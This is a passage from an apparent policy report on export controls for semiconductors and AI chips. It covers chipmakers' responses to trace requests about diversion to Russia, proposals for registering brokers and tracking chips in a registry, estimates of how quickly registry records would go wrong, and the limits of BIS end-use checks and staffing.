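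| Company | Trace requests since the 2022 invasion | Response | Checks on distributors' export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | At least 23 | Answered all 23, within about four months | Part of its distributor audits, but not every distributor every year |
| Analog Devices | 20 | None by March 2024 | Part of its distributor audits, with a plan to cover every distributor yearly from fiscal 2025 |
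| Intel | Total unclear | Answered 31, in one to 14 months | No routine audits for export controls |
| Texas Instruments | More than 100 | None by 18 July 2024 | No routine audits for export controls |

AMD's answers included the date of manufacture and, for some products, the shipping date, distributor and intended end user. A maker can therefore sometimes follow even an ordinary chip to its distributor's customer. Intel was less helpful in one case, referring investigators who asked about its distributors to the list on its public website. Analog Devices told the subcommittee that it contacted Conflict Armament Research in July 2024, after learning that the US government trusted the group.

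Damien Spleeters of Conflict Armament Research told the subcommittee in written testimony that chip companies had little visibility "beyond one or two layers" of distribution (Spleeters 2024). All four makers told the subcommittee that their direct customers were not the main source of diversion, which suggests that most of it happened in later sales.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, Analog Devices reviewed its own sales and identified three risks: sales by brokers to distributors, resale on the open market, and resale through other companies' websites. It prohibited these sales and set up a "Grey Market Mitigation Team" to search sales, order and inventory data for warning signs. In fiscal 2023, the team blocked $66 million of sales it found suspicious, some of which may have been legitimate.

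Texas Instruments sold chips on its own website without asking who would use them. When BIS asked about a buyer who appeared to be helping Russia, the company could supply only its standard online certification, a box buyers ticked to say the chips were not for military use. In July 2023 Texas Instruments received a tip, with photographs of boxes, about a customer of its largest distributor. Texas Instruments and the distributor both blocked the customer, but Texas Instruments did not audit the distributor. It told Fortune (2024) that any shipment of its chips to Russia was unauthorized and that it investigated evidence of diversion.

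All four makers could have found more suspicious buyers if they had looked. In early 2024 BIS gave them customs data and asked them to compare it with their sales records, including any they had of their distributors' customers. Each found companies that might be supplying Russia. AMD then ran a special search in commercial risk software and found 11 more. KSE Institute had used similar data in a June 2023 study. Several banks contacted KSE afterward to ask how they could use its data, but no chip maker did.

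The duty to inquire did not require the makers to search for such data. The subcommittee contrasted this with US anti-money-laundering law, which requires banks to monitor customers and report suspicious activity. In 2013 two regulators each fined TD Bank $37.5 million for failing to report such activity in time. The comparison has limits, because a bank can watch an account for as long as the customer keeps it, whereas a chip maker may see only the first sale.

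The subcommittee recommended that chipmakers audit every distributor each year, but its findings do not show how much this would help. AMD and Analog Devices did more than the other two to check their distributors, but investigators kept finding their chips in Russian weapons. An audit can catch a distributor that ignores the rules, but may miss one whose customers lie to it.

### What controls did to volumes and prices

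Some diversion was easy to see in export totals. The four makers' combined unit exports to Armenia, Finland, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Turkey nearly doubled from 2021 to 2022. In 2023, exports to Kazakhstan were still more than 550 times their 2021 level. But the main routes to Russia ran through Hong Kong and mainland China, which already bought far more chips than these countries. Exports to Hong Kong and mainland China fell from 2021 to 2023, and chips for Russia could pass unnoticed among the rest.

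Estimates of Russia's imports depend on whose records researchers use. A January 2024 KSE study, cited by the subcommittee, found that Russia imported $1.04 billion of battlefield goods a month before the 2022 sanctions, $565 million a month in the six months after them, and $932 million a month from January to October 2023. By that measure, the controls had cut imports by only 10 per cent after a year and a half.

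*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a later KSE study of 50 types of war-critical goods, found that imports had fallen by more than half for an extended period. The study used exports reported by Russia's trading partners because Russia no longer publishes detailed customs data. Those partners have reasons to hide this trade, and the researchers acknowledge that their method undercounts evasion, so imports probably fell by less than the study found.

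Their figures also suggest that pressure on banks can work faster than pressure on sellers. India's exports to Russia of one group of these goods, which includes electronic components and cameras, rose from between $1 million and $10 million a month in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September. In July, a senior US Treasury official had reportedly warned Indian banks about financing such trade. The timing fits, although India and Russia may also have had their own reasons to reduce the trade.

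Controls raised prices, but it is uncertain by how much. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in the second edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, estimate that in 2025 Russia paid China about 300 per cent more than other customers did for the same categories of goods, but Russia already paid China a premium in 2021. Across all its suppliers, Russia paid less than 50 per cent above the world price for most of the war. The premium on Chinese goods was smallest for two groups that include integrated circuits and wireless equipment, so the 300 per cent figure is a poor guide to what Russia pays for chips.

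Higher prices can make a trade look larger than it is. The value of Chinese ball bearings exported to Russia rose 76 per cent from 2021 to 2024 while the volume fell 13 per cent, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*, so the average price roughly doubled.

Partly stopping smuggling may matter more for AI accelerators than for missile chips. A missile needs few chips, so even a little smuggling can supply many missiles. Training a large AI model takes thousands of accelerators, so halving the supply would slow a developer down even if smuggling continued.

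### Registering brokers

Part 129 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) already requires people who arrange arms deals on behalf of others to register with the State Department, get approval for certain deals, keep records and report their activities each year. The rules apply to Americans anywhere, to foreigners in the United States, and to foreign companies that Americans own or control.

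A similar rule for AI chips would give BIS a list of resellers and make it an offence to trade without registering. Prosecutors could then act against an unregistered dealer without proving it knew about a diversion. BIS could also tell distributors to sell only to registered resellers, which would put the burden on companies that US officials can reach. C4ADS has called for stronger and more consistently enforced checks on intermediaries, though not for this scheme.

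One argument against registration is that smugglers can register too. Hao Global lied to Lenovo's compliance team about who would use the chips, and could presumably have lied on a registration form. A rule modelled on ITAR would also leave out independent foreign dealers, who handle many of the later sales. It might not cover every American reseller either, because an ITAR broker acts for someone else and many chip dealers buy and sell on their own account. Small honest resellers would bear much of the cost.

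### Conditions in licences

BIS can require a licence holder to follow its chips as a condition of the sale. According to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), the January 2026 policy on H200 sales to China requires licence holders to identify and document downstream users, restrict resale and re-export, and prevent unauthorized remote access. These conditions go well beyond the ordinary duty to inquire because they apply even without a red flag. A company that breaks them also risks being refused its next licence.

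Tang and Tran doubt that BIS can verify compliance inside China, where shell companies can hide the real user and civilian and military organizations often work together. By June 2026 Nvidia had earned nothing from its H200 licences, so there was little experience to show whether BIS could. Licence conditions also do not cover chips that smugglers export without a licence.

The 2025 guidance recommends contracts in which each customer promises to pass the export rules on to the next. Defence contractors had trouble getting their subcontractors to accept similar terms, even though the Pentagon was the final customer and could withhold payment. A chain of resales may have no customer with that power, and a seller would have to sue a company it has never dealt with to enforce the terms.

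### Later transfers under the November 2026 rule

The November 2026 rule covers later transfers more explicitly. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule's control on data centres that serve Chinese companies binds whoever currently holds the chips, even if they took no part in the original sale. The control also still applies when someone builds an American chip into a foreign-made product.

Suppose a Spanish data centre buys 1,000 used H100s from a bankrupt cloud company. Their combined processing performance is about 15.8 million units, above the rule's threshold of 12 million. The data centre needs a US licence if it later rents all of them to a company with a parent in Shenzhen, even though it bought nothing from Nvidia and the chips never moved. Under BIS's definition, a change in end use or end user within a country counts as a transfer, even without a resale.

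In the five countries that BIS singled out for their risk of diversion, including Malaysia, the licence requirement also covers transfers within the country. A Malaysian data centre operator that sells its servers to another company in Malaysia may therefore have to apply to BIS for a licence.

Second-hand buyers will have trouble complying. The data-centre control depends on knowledge, and a company that buys servers from an insolvency administrator may never have heard of it. If the company's owners know the rule and ignore it, BIS can act only after it learns about the rental. Extending the law makes more people liable without giving BIS more information about them.

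### Paying informants

Informants could supply some of that information, because employees, drivers and warehouse staff may know about sales that left no documents for an auditor to find. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people whose original information leads to fines for export violations, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program* (2026). They would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected, along with confidentiality and protection from retaliation by employers. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report.

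The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 20 May 2026. A House committee approved the House version in April, but the full House had not voted on it by late May.

The bill addresses two reasons why defence contractors reported so few counterfeits by protecting the identity of informants and rewarding them for the risk they take. ERAI's experience suggests that anonymity alone can increase reporting.

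The rewards may be too small, however. YAC News reported that the Commerce Department had fined six companies a total of $5.6 million since January 2025 over exports to Russia. Rewards of 10 to 30 per cent would have given informants between $560,000 and $1.7 million in total, or about $93,000 to $280,000 per case. An insider at a large smuggling operation could make more by staying quiet. Fines in AI chip cases may be larger, but BIS has to collect them before it can pay anyone, which is difficult when the smuggler's money is in China. The programme would therefore work best against companies with assets in the United States.

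BIS would also need staff to follow up on the tips. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated, and they say the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for fiscal 2027 would not fully close the gap.

### Who gains from an honest record?

Most holders of an AI chip have some reason to keep an honest record of it and some reason not to.

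| Holder | What an honest record offers | Why the holder may avoid one |
|---|---|---|
| Maker or server builder | Protects its licences and lets it answer investigators | Evidence of diversion may force it to drop a customer |
| Authorized distributor | Protects its contract with the maker | The maker could use it to sell to the distributor's customers directly |
| Independent reseller or broker | Reassures careful buyers | Customers could go straight to its supplier |
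| Data centre | Makes it easier to lease, insure or sell equipment | Takes staff time, especially when the equipment is leaving anyway |
| Lawful second-hand buyer | Shows that the chip is not stolen or illegally exported | A chip without papers may be cheaper |
| Barred buyer | Nothing beyond proof that the chip is genuine | It would expose the violation |

The record is most likely to fail when a data centre sells to a reseller. The data centre is finished with the chip, the reseller wants to protect its sources, and the maker is not involved. At least one of them would need an incentive to report the sale.

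Repair and software support could give holders a reason to keep records, because they bring the current holder back to the maker. BIS already treats a request to service or upgrade a chip as a red flag if the chip may have been exported without a required licence. A company that goes ahead without resolving that doubt risks committing a violation itself. A holder with a complete history of the chip can resolve it.

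Makers could add to that value by transferring the warranty to a second-hand buyer who registers the serial numbers and passes the usual customer checks. If a used server sells for $200,000 without papers, and the remaining warranty and support are worth another 10 per cent, the seller would gain $20,000 by documenting the sale, probably far more than the paperwork costs. But a smuggler paying one and a half times the ordinary price would offer $300,000. The warranty might persuade sellers who would otherwise not bother with records, but not those willing to deal with smugglers. It would still help investigators, because a larger share of the remaining undocumented sales would be suspicious.

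Nvidia may have little reason to offer such a warranty. It earns its money from new chips, and a better second-hand market would compete with them. If it refused support to every unregistered chip, it would gain control over lawful resale and penalize honest buyers whose sellers had lost the paperwork. The refusal would hurt many buyers of smuggled chips less, because they have already accepted going without Nvidia's support.

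Faster export approval may be a stronger incentive for resellers than a warranty. Rudometkin, the reseller with customers in Malaysia, was willing to adopt Nvidia's tracking software to get faster approval. BIS could offer faster approval to resellers that report each onward sale, though this would reward only those that need new chips from authorized sellers.

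## What would an AI chip registry record, and where would it lose track?

An AI chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location, and update the entry whenever the chip changed hands. The entries would probably be accurate while chip makers and large server builders were filing the reports. They would become less reliable at resale, repair and scrapping, when companies that gain little from reporting would have to file. BIS does not have a registry, although a bill before Congress would allow one.

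### What BIS can see now

BIS's export filings and licence applications record shipments, and nobody updates them when a customer later sells its chips. Suppose a data centre imports 1,000 H100s, sells 400 to a company nearby and buys 200 second-hand from another. It now holds 800, but the export filings still show 1,000. An inspector would not know how many chips to expect or which serial numbers to look for.

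Auditors could learn more by comparing documents. Avellar and Grunewald suggest taking a random sample of exported chips and tracing each from the maker to the data centre through purchase orders, invoices, air waybills, carriers' tracking data and warehouse receipts. They expect language models to do much of the reading. BIS already has the authority to review such documents, though it is unclear how systematically it does so. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low, because companies can forge documents and because auditors often could not trace a chip beyond American companies and their foreign subsidiaries.

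The inventory logs of Data Center Validated End Users are the closest thing to a registry because they list what is on site. But the operators report only twice a year, so a chip that left in January might not be missed until July. BIS has also vetted these operators already, so they are probably not the ones it most needs to watch. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS could require the same logs from others.

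### Who would report, and to whom

The registry idea dates from 2023. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommended that BIS require a report from anyone who exports or re-exports a high-performance AI chip, or transfers one within a foreign country. The report would give the chip's serial number and model, the end user, and the facility meant to house it. BIS staff would collect the reports in a database or even a spreadsheet. Grunewald and Aird credited much of the idea to Tim Fist of CNAS, which published a related working paper, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, later that month.

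One precedent is a rule that, from 1996, required American exporters to report shipments of some high-performance computers to BIS after sending them. The rule is no longer in use. Critics of the computer controls argued that the technology was advancing too fast for fixed limits and that buyers could link weaker machines together. A registry for AI chips would face the same problem, since somebody would have to keep deciding which chips are powerful enough to include.

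Later proposals differ mainly in when the record starts and who has to keep it up to date. Convergence Analysis, a research group, examined a US policy that would register chips when they are made and then require reports of transfers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also starts at the factory, but would have an international body keep the record. Its aim is to make a worldwide pause in training very powerful AI possible, so the record would need to cover chips in every country, including the United States. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would require owners and data-centre operators to register the chips they have and update the entry with each sale. It rates this as feasible in under a year.

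A stricter design would require a licence for every transfer. The seller would have to name the chips, the recipient and any further transfers it planned. Holders with a good compliance record could skip the licence if they reported each resale or move. An unreported sale would then be an offence in itself, and prosecutors would not have to show that the chip reached a barred buyer. But BIS would have to process many more applications, and honest sellers would have to wait for approval.

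The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have let the Commerce Department keep a registry of exported chips, with each chip's location and current end user. Only companies with an export licence or other authorization would have had to supply the data, so a dealer who resold chips without a licence would not have had to report them. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the annual defence bill in June, would let Commerce demand data from a much wider group.

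| Proposal | Who would report | When | Who would keep the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird | Exporters, re-exporters and companies that transfer chips within a foreign country | Each export or transfer | BIS |
| Convergence Analysis | Chip makers, then companies that transfer chips | Manufacture, then each transfer | BIS |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Chip makers, then holders | Manufacture, then each transfer | An international body |
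| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Owners and data-centre operators | At registration, then each sale | A central regulator |
| U.S. House amendment | Anyone Commerce chooses who helps design, make, sell, guard, distribute or export the chips | Left to Commerce | Commerce |

The Senate bill and the House amendment both permit a record without requiring one. They mainly require a "chip security mechanism", and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that on-site audits or inventories are only one of about four mechanisms Commerce could choose. Congress could therefore pass the bill and still leave BIS without a registry. In November, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) listed the Chip Security Act among three chip bills that senators might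 add to the defence bill. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that leaders of both chambers had already agreed to include three bills and that the text was due within days, so the details may change.

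Few of the proposals specify who could read the registry. The U.S. House amendment would apply the confidentiality section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which generally keeps companies' licensing information from the public. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also prevent a second-hand buyer from checking whether the seller was the registered owner. Closed records weakened GIDEP too, since contractors could not see most of the warnings that government agencies filed. As a compromise, a buyer could enter a serial number and the seller's name and learn only whether they match. Sellers would then have a reason to keep their entries current, because a mismatch could lose them the sale.

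### Following one chip

The table tracks a single H100 through a registry that requires a report at every step. None of the proposals sets out all eight reports, so the second column lists the company most likely to have the information for each one.

| Event to report | Who would report it | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip maker | The chip has no entry, so later reports have nothing to match |
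| Mounting on a baseboard | Chip maker or its assembler | The board's number does not lead to the chip |
| Server assembly | Server builder | A report that a server has been sold does not update the chips inside it |
| Export | Exporter | The registry still places the chip in the exporter's country |
| Installation | Data centre | A chip that went missing on the way looks like one whose paperwork is late |
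| Board swap | Data centre and repair centre | The registry lists the wrong chips in the server and loses those on the old board |
| Resale abroad | Seller, and ideally the buyer | The first data centre remains the listed holder |
| Scrapping | Last holder and recycler | A dead chip remains listed as working |

The early steps are the easiest to record because few companies are involved and they already have the data. Grunewald and Aird expected exporters to get most of it from the software they use to track sales. But a registry that began at export would miss sales inside the United States, such as Lenovo's sale of H100 boards to Hao Global. Smugglers who then took the boards abroad without reporting the export would never appear in it. The U.S. House amendment has this gap, since it exempts chips in the United States. A registry that began at manufacture would at least show that the boards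 had gone to Hao Global, if Lenovo had to report the sale.

Dealers sell servers, so a registry has to connect each server to the chips inside it. *ICtoken* (Balla, Zhao and Koushanfar, 2024) describes one way to do this, using a prototype blockchain ledger, which is a shared database that is hard to alter. Each chip has its own identifier. The ledger computes a board's identifier from those of its chips, and a device's identifier from those of its boards, so the device's record can be used to trace every chip inside it. Owners must enrol before they receive a chip, and the previous owner signs each transfer with a private key.

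Their design works well for a chip that moves steadily from the factory to a user, but it can't record a repair. The ledger accepts a board identifier only for a chip that doesn't have one yet, so a technician who moved a chip to a new board could not enter the change. Nor can a chip return to an earlier production stage. Once somebody reports a chip as defective, the ledger rejects further transfers, so its owner could not record sending it to a repair shop or recycler. The designers could add these steps, but anyone with permission to detach a chip from its board in the record could also do so falsely, perhaps to make it look as if a smuggled chip had gone for repair.

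Repairs would be common enough to matter. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which found that technicians replaced about 0.45 per cent of them each year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would need about 450 replacements a year. If technicians swapped the whole eight-chip board each time, up to 3,600 chips a year would change machines.

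### Retired chips

Several proposals call for tracking chips until they are destroyed. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a registry with mandatory reports of possession, transfer and decommissioning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry that tracks chips from fabrication to destruction with nuclear inspectors' accounting of uranium and plutonium.

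An owner could falsely declare a chip destroyed and then sell it, so decommissioning would need a second party, such as an accredited recycler, to check each serial number, destroy the chip and confirm the destruction to the registry. The registry would then close the number permanently, and any later appearance of it in a repair request or on another chip would be a sign of fraud.

This check would be less reliable for dead chips. The recycler could verify a working chip's identity electronically before destroying it, but would have to rely on a dead chip's markings, which a smuggler could have copied from a working chip. Returning dead chips to the maker would be safer, because the maker can better recognize its own product.

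Reports of loss and theft need similar treatment. If owners could report chips as stolen without an investigation, a false theft report would be as useful to a smuggler as a false report of destruction.

### How quickly the entries would go wrong

Nobody knows how reliably dealers would report their sales, so the figures here are illustrative. If dealers report 90 per cent of sales, and each failure to report is independent of the others, a chip sold five times has a 59 per cent chance of having a complete record (0.9⁵). For nine in ten such chips to have complete records, dealers would have to report about 98 per cent of sales.

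In practice, failures would cluster. Dealers sell servers in batches, so one missed report could make hundreds of entries wrong. A chip that reaches one careless dealer may also be more likely to reach another. The registry would therefore be more accurate than average for chips that stayed with careful companies and less accurate for chips in the grey market.

The second example is a whole registry of 100,000 chips. Suppose 10 per cent of them change hands each year and sellers record 90 per cent of those sales. About 1,000 sales a year go unrecorded. After three years, about 2,970 chips have at least one sale missing from their history, slightly fewer than 3,000 because a few are missing more than one.

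Later reports would reveal some of these errors. If company A sells a chip to B without reporting it, and B then reports selling it to C, the registry receives a report from a company that it doesn't list as the owner. After three years, later reports would have corrected about 260 of the 2,970 entries, and the other 2,710 or so would still name the wrong current holder.

Smugglers could hide among these errors. Suppose they had also diverted 500 of the 100,000 chips. If inspectors checked every entry, they would find about 3,500 chips that were not with the listed holder or had a gap in their history, and only about one in seven of those would have been diverted. If sellers recorded 99 per cent of sales, honest gaps would fall to about 300, and most of the discrepancies would be diversions. Better reporting by honest companies would therefore help investigators even if smugglers never reported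 truthfully.

Requiring reports from both buyer and seller would improve the record. If each remembered to report 90 per cent of the time, independently, both would forget only 1 per cent of sales, and a chip sold five times would have at least one report of every sale 95 per cent of the time. In 18 per cent of sales the registry would receive only one report and could ask the other company what happened. This would catch forgotten reports but not collusion, because a smuggler's supplier and customer would both stay silent.

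Regular counts could catch some unreported sales. Nuclear accounting compares the material that should be on site with what inspectors measure, and a chip registry could do the same. A data centre that began the year with 1,000 chips, received 200 and disposed of 150 should have 1,050. If it counts only 1,010, then 40 are missing. Annual counts would also correct honest mistakes before they build up.

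A registry could lose track of smuggled chips if it relied on owners to count their own. Grunewald and Aird describe a scheme in which a front company runs a real cloud service abroad, sends about 80 per cent of its chips to China and keeps the rest for its customers. Such a company would report its purchases accurately and then claim to still have every chip. The registry would show no discrepancy until an outsider checked. Grunewald and Aird therefore thought that a reporting rule needed random inspections or requests to mail in particular chips, although they suggested that BIS could start with the reports alone.

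### Making the last holder responsible

A registry would work better if holders faced consequences for failing to report sales. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that if somebody diverts a chip, the last holder on record should be held responsible. A data centre that sold 100 chips would then want to report the sale, since it would remain responsible for them until it did. A buyer would have less reason to hide the purchase, because the seller would insist on naming it.

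This would be much stricter than the present rule, which usually depends on what the seller knew. It could punish companies that were robbed or made clerical errors. Regulators could soften it by excusing companies that show they lost the chips honestly, but smugglers would make the same claim.

Shell companies are the greater difficulty. A reseller could truthfully report a sale to a newly formed company, which could then send the chips to China and close. The record would be accurate up to that sale, but the company responsible for the chips would no longer exist. The enrolment step in Balla and colleagues' ledger could help if someone checked each company before it received any chips. Without that check, making the last recorded holder responsible would shift the risk to whichever company had the least to lose.

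### Objections to a registry

Grunewald and Aird estimated that a registry with random checks would cost BIS $10 million to $12 million a year, mostly for staff. That is 2 to 3 per cent of the agency's requested budget for fiscal 2027. They also estimated that each exporting company would need about one full-time employee. Data storage would cost almost nothing. An entry in Balla and colleagues' ledger takes up 714 bytes, so ten updates for each of 10 million chips would take up about 71 gigabytes, which would fit on a memory stick.

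The staffing estimate is probably too low now. In 2023, Grunewald and Aird expected that a determined smuggling effort could move 5,500 chips into China in 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 150 to 200,000. Epoch AI's later median for that year was 280,000. The staffing estimate also leaves out what data centres and resellers abroad would spend on counting chips and reporting repairs. Most of the expense would come from investigating mismatched entries, so it would depend on how well companies reported.

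Companies may also object to giving a government a list of their customers and equipment. Brokers, who guard their sources, would be especially reluctant. Grunewald and Aird reply that the registry would monitor few individuals, because large companies own almost all controlled AI chips. They also point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already requires annual reports on some devices containing radioactive material. Exporters already give the government confidential details of each shipment, and a registry would not need prices, which are among the most sensitive details of a sale. These replies are stronger for American exporters than for foreign companies, which would be reporting to another country's government.

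Foreign cooperation is harder to secure. Convergence Analysis found no US precedent for requiring two foreign organizations to report a transfer between them. The government could try to create this duty by widening its Foreign Direct Product Rules, which apply US export law to some goods made abroad with American technology, and by cutting off companies that refused to comply. Convergence Analysis expected substantial opposition from US allies. The U.S. House amendment reflects part of the problem, since it directs Commerce to work out how its rules would apply in countries whose laws protect data privacy or require data to stay within their borders.

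An international body would be easier for allies to accept, but Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that it might have no formal power over governments. They suggest that customs agencies could seize unregistered chips and that suppliers could deny violators firmware updates. China would have little reason to help the United States find smuggled chips, but an inspector in Malaysia could still show that a chip was missing from its registered site without finding it in Shenzhen, if Malaysia permitted the inspection.

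A registry that covered only new exports would also miss every chip sold before it began. Makers could name the first buyer of many of these chips, and owners could declare what they have, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes. Holders of smuggled chips would not declare them. Chips that honest owners failed to declare would look like smuggled ones, so a registry would need a period for owners to correct their entries without penalty.

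The gap would shrink as newer chips arrived. As another illustration, if total computing power doubled every year and every new chip entered the registry, unregistered chips would provide half of the total after one year and an eighth after three, even if none were retired. The older chips would still be useful to a buyer who could get nothing better.

Finally, the database would be a target for thieves who want to know where the most valuable chips are and for foreign governments that want to know how many each laboratory has. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could use tracking features on chips to obtain location data from sensitive government and military systems. The warning is about the chips themselves, but a central list could reveal similar information. Leaving chips in the United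 States out of the database would reduce this risk, but the database would then miss the sales that Hao Global exploited.

Storing less would be a better protection. The registry could give each site a code and keep the addresses in a separate system. With a public ledger such as Balla and colleagues', anyone who worked out which identifier belonged to a company could follow everything it owned. Making a ledger hard to alter also does not stop people from entering false information.

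### Covering fewer chips

A smaller registry that recorded only the first sale could avoid many of these problems. When Convergence Analysis studied the question, Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 per cent of the market for high-end AI chips, so the government would need to deal with only two or three companies. It could set up such a registry quickly and use it to find the first buyer of any chip that turned up in the wrong place. However, most known smuggling happens after the first sale, and Nvidia should already have much of the information the registry would collect.

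Another version would cover only large holdings, on the grounds that a few chips matter little. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that a data centre capable of training a leading model needs so many chips that random audits would probably catch diversion on that scale. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* adds that spreading a training run over many small sites is less efficient and so takes more chips in total, which makes it harder to evade a registry that covers most of the world's computing power.

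*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives one megawatt of power, or roughly 1,000 H100s, as a possible threshold for registering data centres. The November 2026 export rule has a similar threshold of about 760 H100s. Known smuggling cases offer some support for focusing on large holders, since two big cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, dominate Epoch AI's table of alleged smuggling. However, investigators and journalists are more likely to notice big cases.

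Any threshold would encourage companies to stay below it. A smuggler could divide 1,400 chips between two companies that appeared unrelated. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that spreading AI chips among many small owners would make them much harder to bring back under control. It suggests that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and steer them towards renting computing power from large data centres. This would make tracking easier, but it would also deny universities and small companies their own machines and give the largest cloud providers more power.

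The two smaller versions would work better together. Makers would register every chip at its first sale, and large data centres would declare what they hold and report each chip that leaves, whoever buys it. The registry would then cover the sale from a data centre to a reseller, the sale most likely to go unreported. It would record that reseller but lose track of the chips after that, unless another large data centre bought them.

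## What do end-use checks find, and what do they miss?

End-use checks can expose customers that do not exist and sites that could not have housed the equipment sent to them. They are worse at detecting chips that were moved after a plausible delivery. Inspectors visit the address in the paperwork and have to tell a working accelerator from a replica. In the largest prosecution so far, US prosecutors allege that replicas took the place of servers that had already gone to China.

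### How BIS checks a customer

BIS makes two kinds of end-use check. In a pre-licence check, before the goods leave the United States, it establishes whether the buyer is genuine. In a post-shipment verification, it checks whether the buyer is complying with the licence and the export rules. According to the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (Commerce Department OIG, 2026), after shipment BIS export compliance specialists search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments, users and destinations. They notify export control officers posted abroad, who visit the site.

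Suppose a Thai cloud company applies to import 100 AI servers. An officer could visit before BIS grants the licence, to confirm that the company exists and has a building with enough power and cooling. Some months after delivery, an officer could return, count the servers and compare their serial numbers with the exporter's.

Neither visit extends to a server's second owner. If the cloud company has sold 40 of the 100, the officer learns only that they are gone and has to ask where they went. An honest company will produce an invoice, so BIS can plan a visit to the buyer, but a dishonest one can say the servers are at another site or away for repair, which the officer then has to disprove.

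BIS also needs the local government's permission to conduct a check. Under a policy it announced in October 2022, BIS can put a company on its Unverified List if the host government prevents a check for 60 days, and can start moving the company to the Entity List after another 60. A check that BIS cannot complete makes it harder for the American seller to ship, according to Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks*, so sellers have a reason to choose customers who will allow checks.

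An unfavourable end-use check is of little use unless somebody acts on it. A May 2026 Commerce Department OIG audit of the Russia and Belarus controls in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 found that BIS had not documented its end-use check process and had no detailed procedures for it. Staff had not sent evidence from inspections to their supervisors for review, and had not always opened an investigative lead after an unfavourable check. Those were the first two years of greatly expanded controls, so the audit may make BIS look worse than it is today. But the Pentagon's agencies had the same problem when suspected counterfeits that staff entered in one database rarely reached GIDEP.

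### Staff and money

BIS received $235 million for fiscal 2026, and the administration has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027 (Torres, 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*), a rise of 91 per cent. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, reports that the request covers 1,077 positions and would add 290 enforcement agents in the United States, 57 positions for generating leads and prosecuting cases, 38 engineers, and 40 export control officers abroad.

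BIS would gain about seven new agents in the US for every new officer overseas. That ratio is sensible for prosecuting American companies and their employees, whom US courts can reach, but this hiring would do much less to help BIS inspect warehouses in countries such as Malaysia.

The agents and 23 support specialists would cost nearly $152 million, Roll Call (2026) reported, or about $486,000 each. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that the agents would pay for themselves through fines. Recent figures give this some support. BIS's enforcement arm had $87 million in fiscal 2025, and its cases that year produced $192 million in penalties and more than $81 million in forfeitures, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. But a few large settlements can make up most of one year's total, and the money comes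 from companies with assets to seize. Checks on small dealers abroad would probably never pay for themselves, even if they found more chips.

Officers also have to divide their time between AI chips and the other goods BIS controls, which GAO noted have included some firearms and ammunition since March 2020. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that a lack of money had limited end-use checks even in countries known to pass semiconductors on to Russia.

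### Blue Lantern and Golden Sentry

Two older programmes check exported weapons. One of them, the State Department's Blue Lantern, covers arms that American companies sell abroad under the department's licences. Officials can check a buyer before issuing the licence, between the licence and the shipment, or after delivery. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that more than a third of the cases closed in fiscal 2024 were unfavourable, and less than a third in fiscal 2025.

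These figures don't mean that a third of American arms exports go astray, because officials choose cases that already look risky, and a case can end badly because a company had no record of the order or would not cooperate. The small fall in 2025 could reflect better behaviour or a different choice of cases. To estimate the rate of diversion, officials would have to pick some buyers at random, and most of those visits would go to honest buyers. BIS faces the same choice with AI chips. It could reserve a fixed share of its visits, say one in five, for random sites. Those visits would catch fewer smugglers but would help BIS learn how common smuggling is.

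The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme covers weapons that the US government itself sells or gives to other governments. Most of them get only routine checks. American officials must track the most sensitive, such as Stinger and Javelin missiles and night-vision devices, by serial number, and count all of them soon after delivery and every year after that. This is the closest existing programme to a chip registry with inspectors.

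The war in Ukraine strained the Pentagon's end-use checks. In January 2024 its Inspector General reported that in June 2023 inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion worth of weapons sent to Ukraine that required them, or 59 per cent. There were too few American staff, and they could not travel freely. The Pentagon also had weak controls on the accuracy of its database, and until December 2022 it had no procedure for inventories in a war zone. The new procedure allowed Ukrainian forces to report some inventories themselves.

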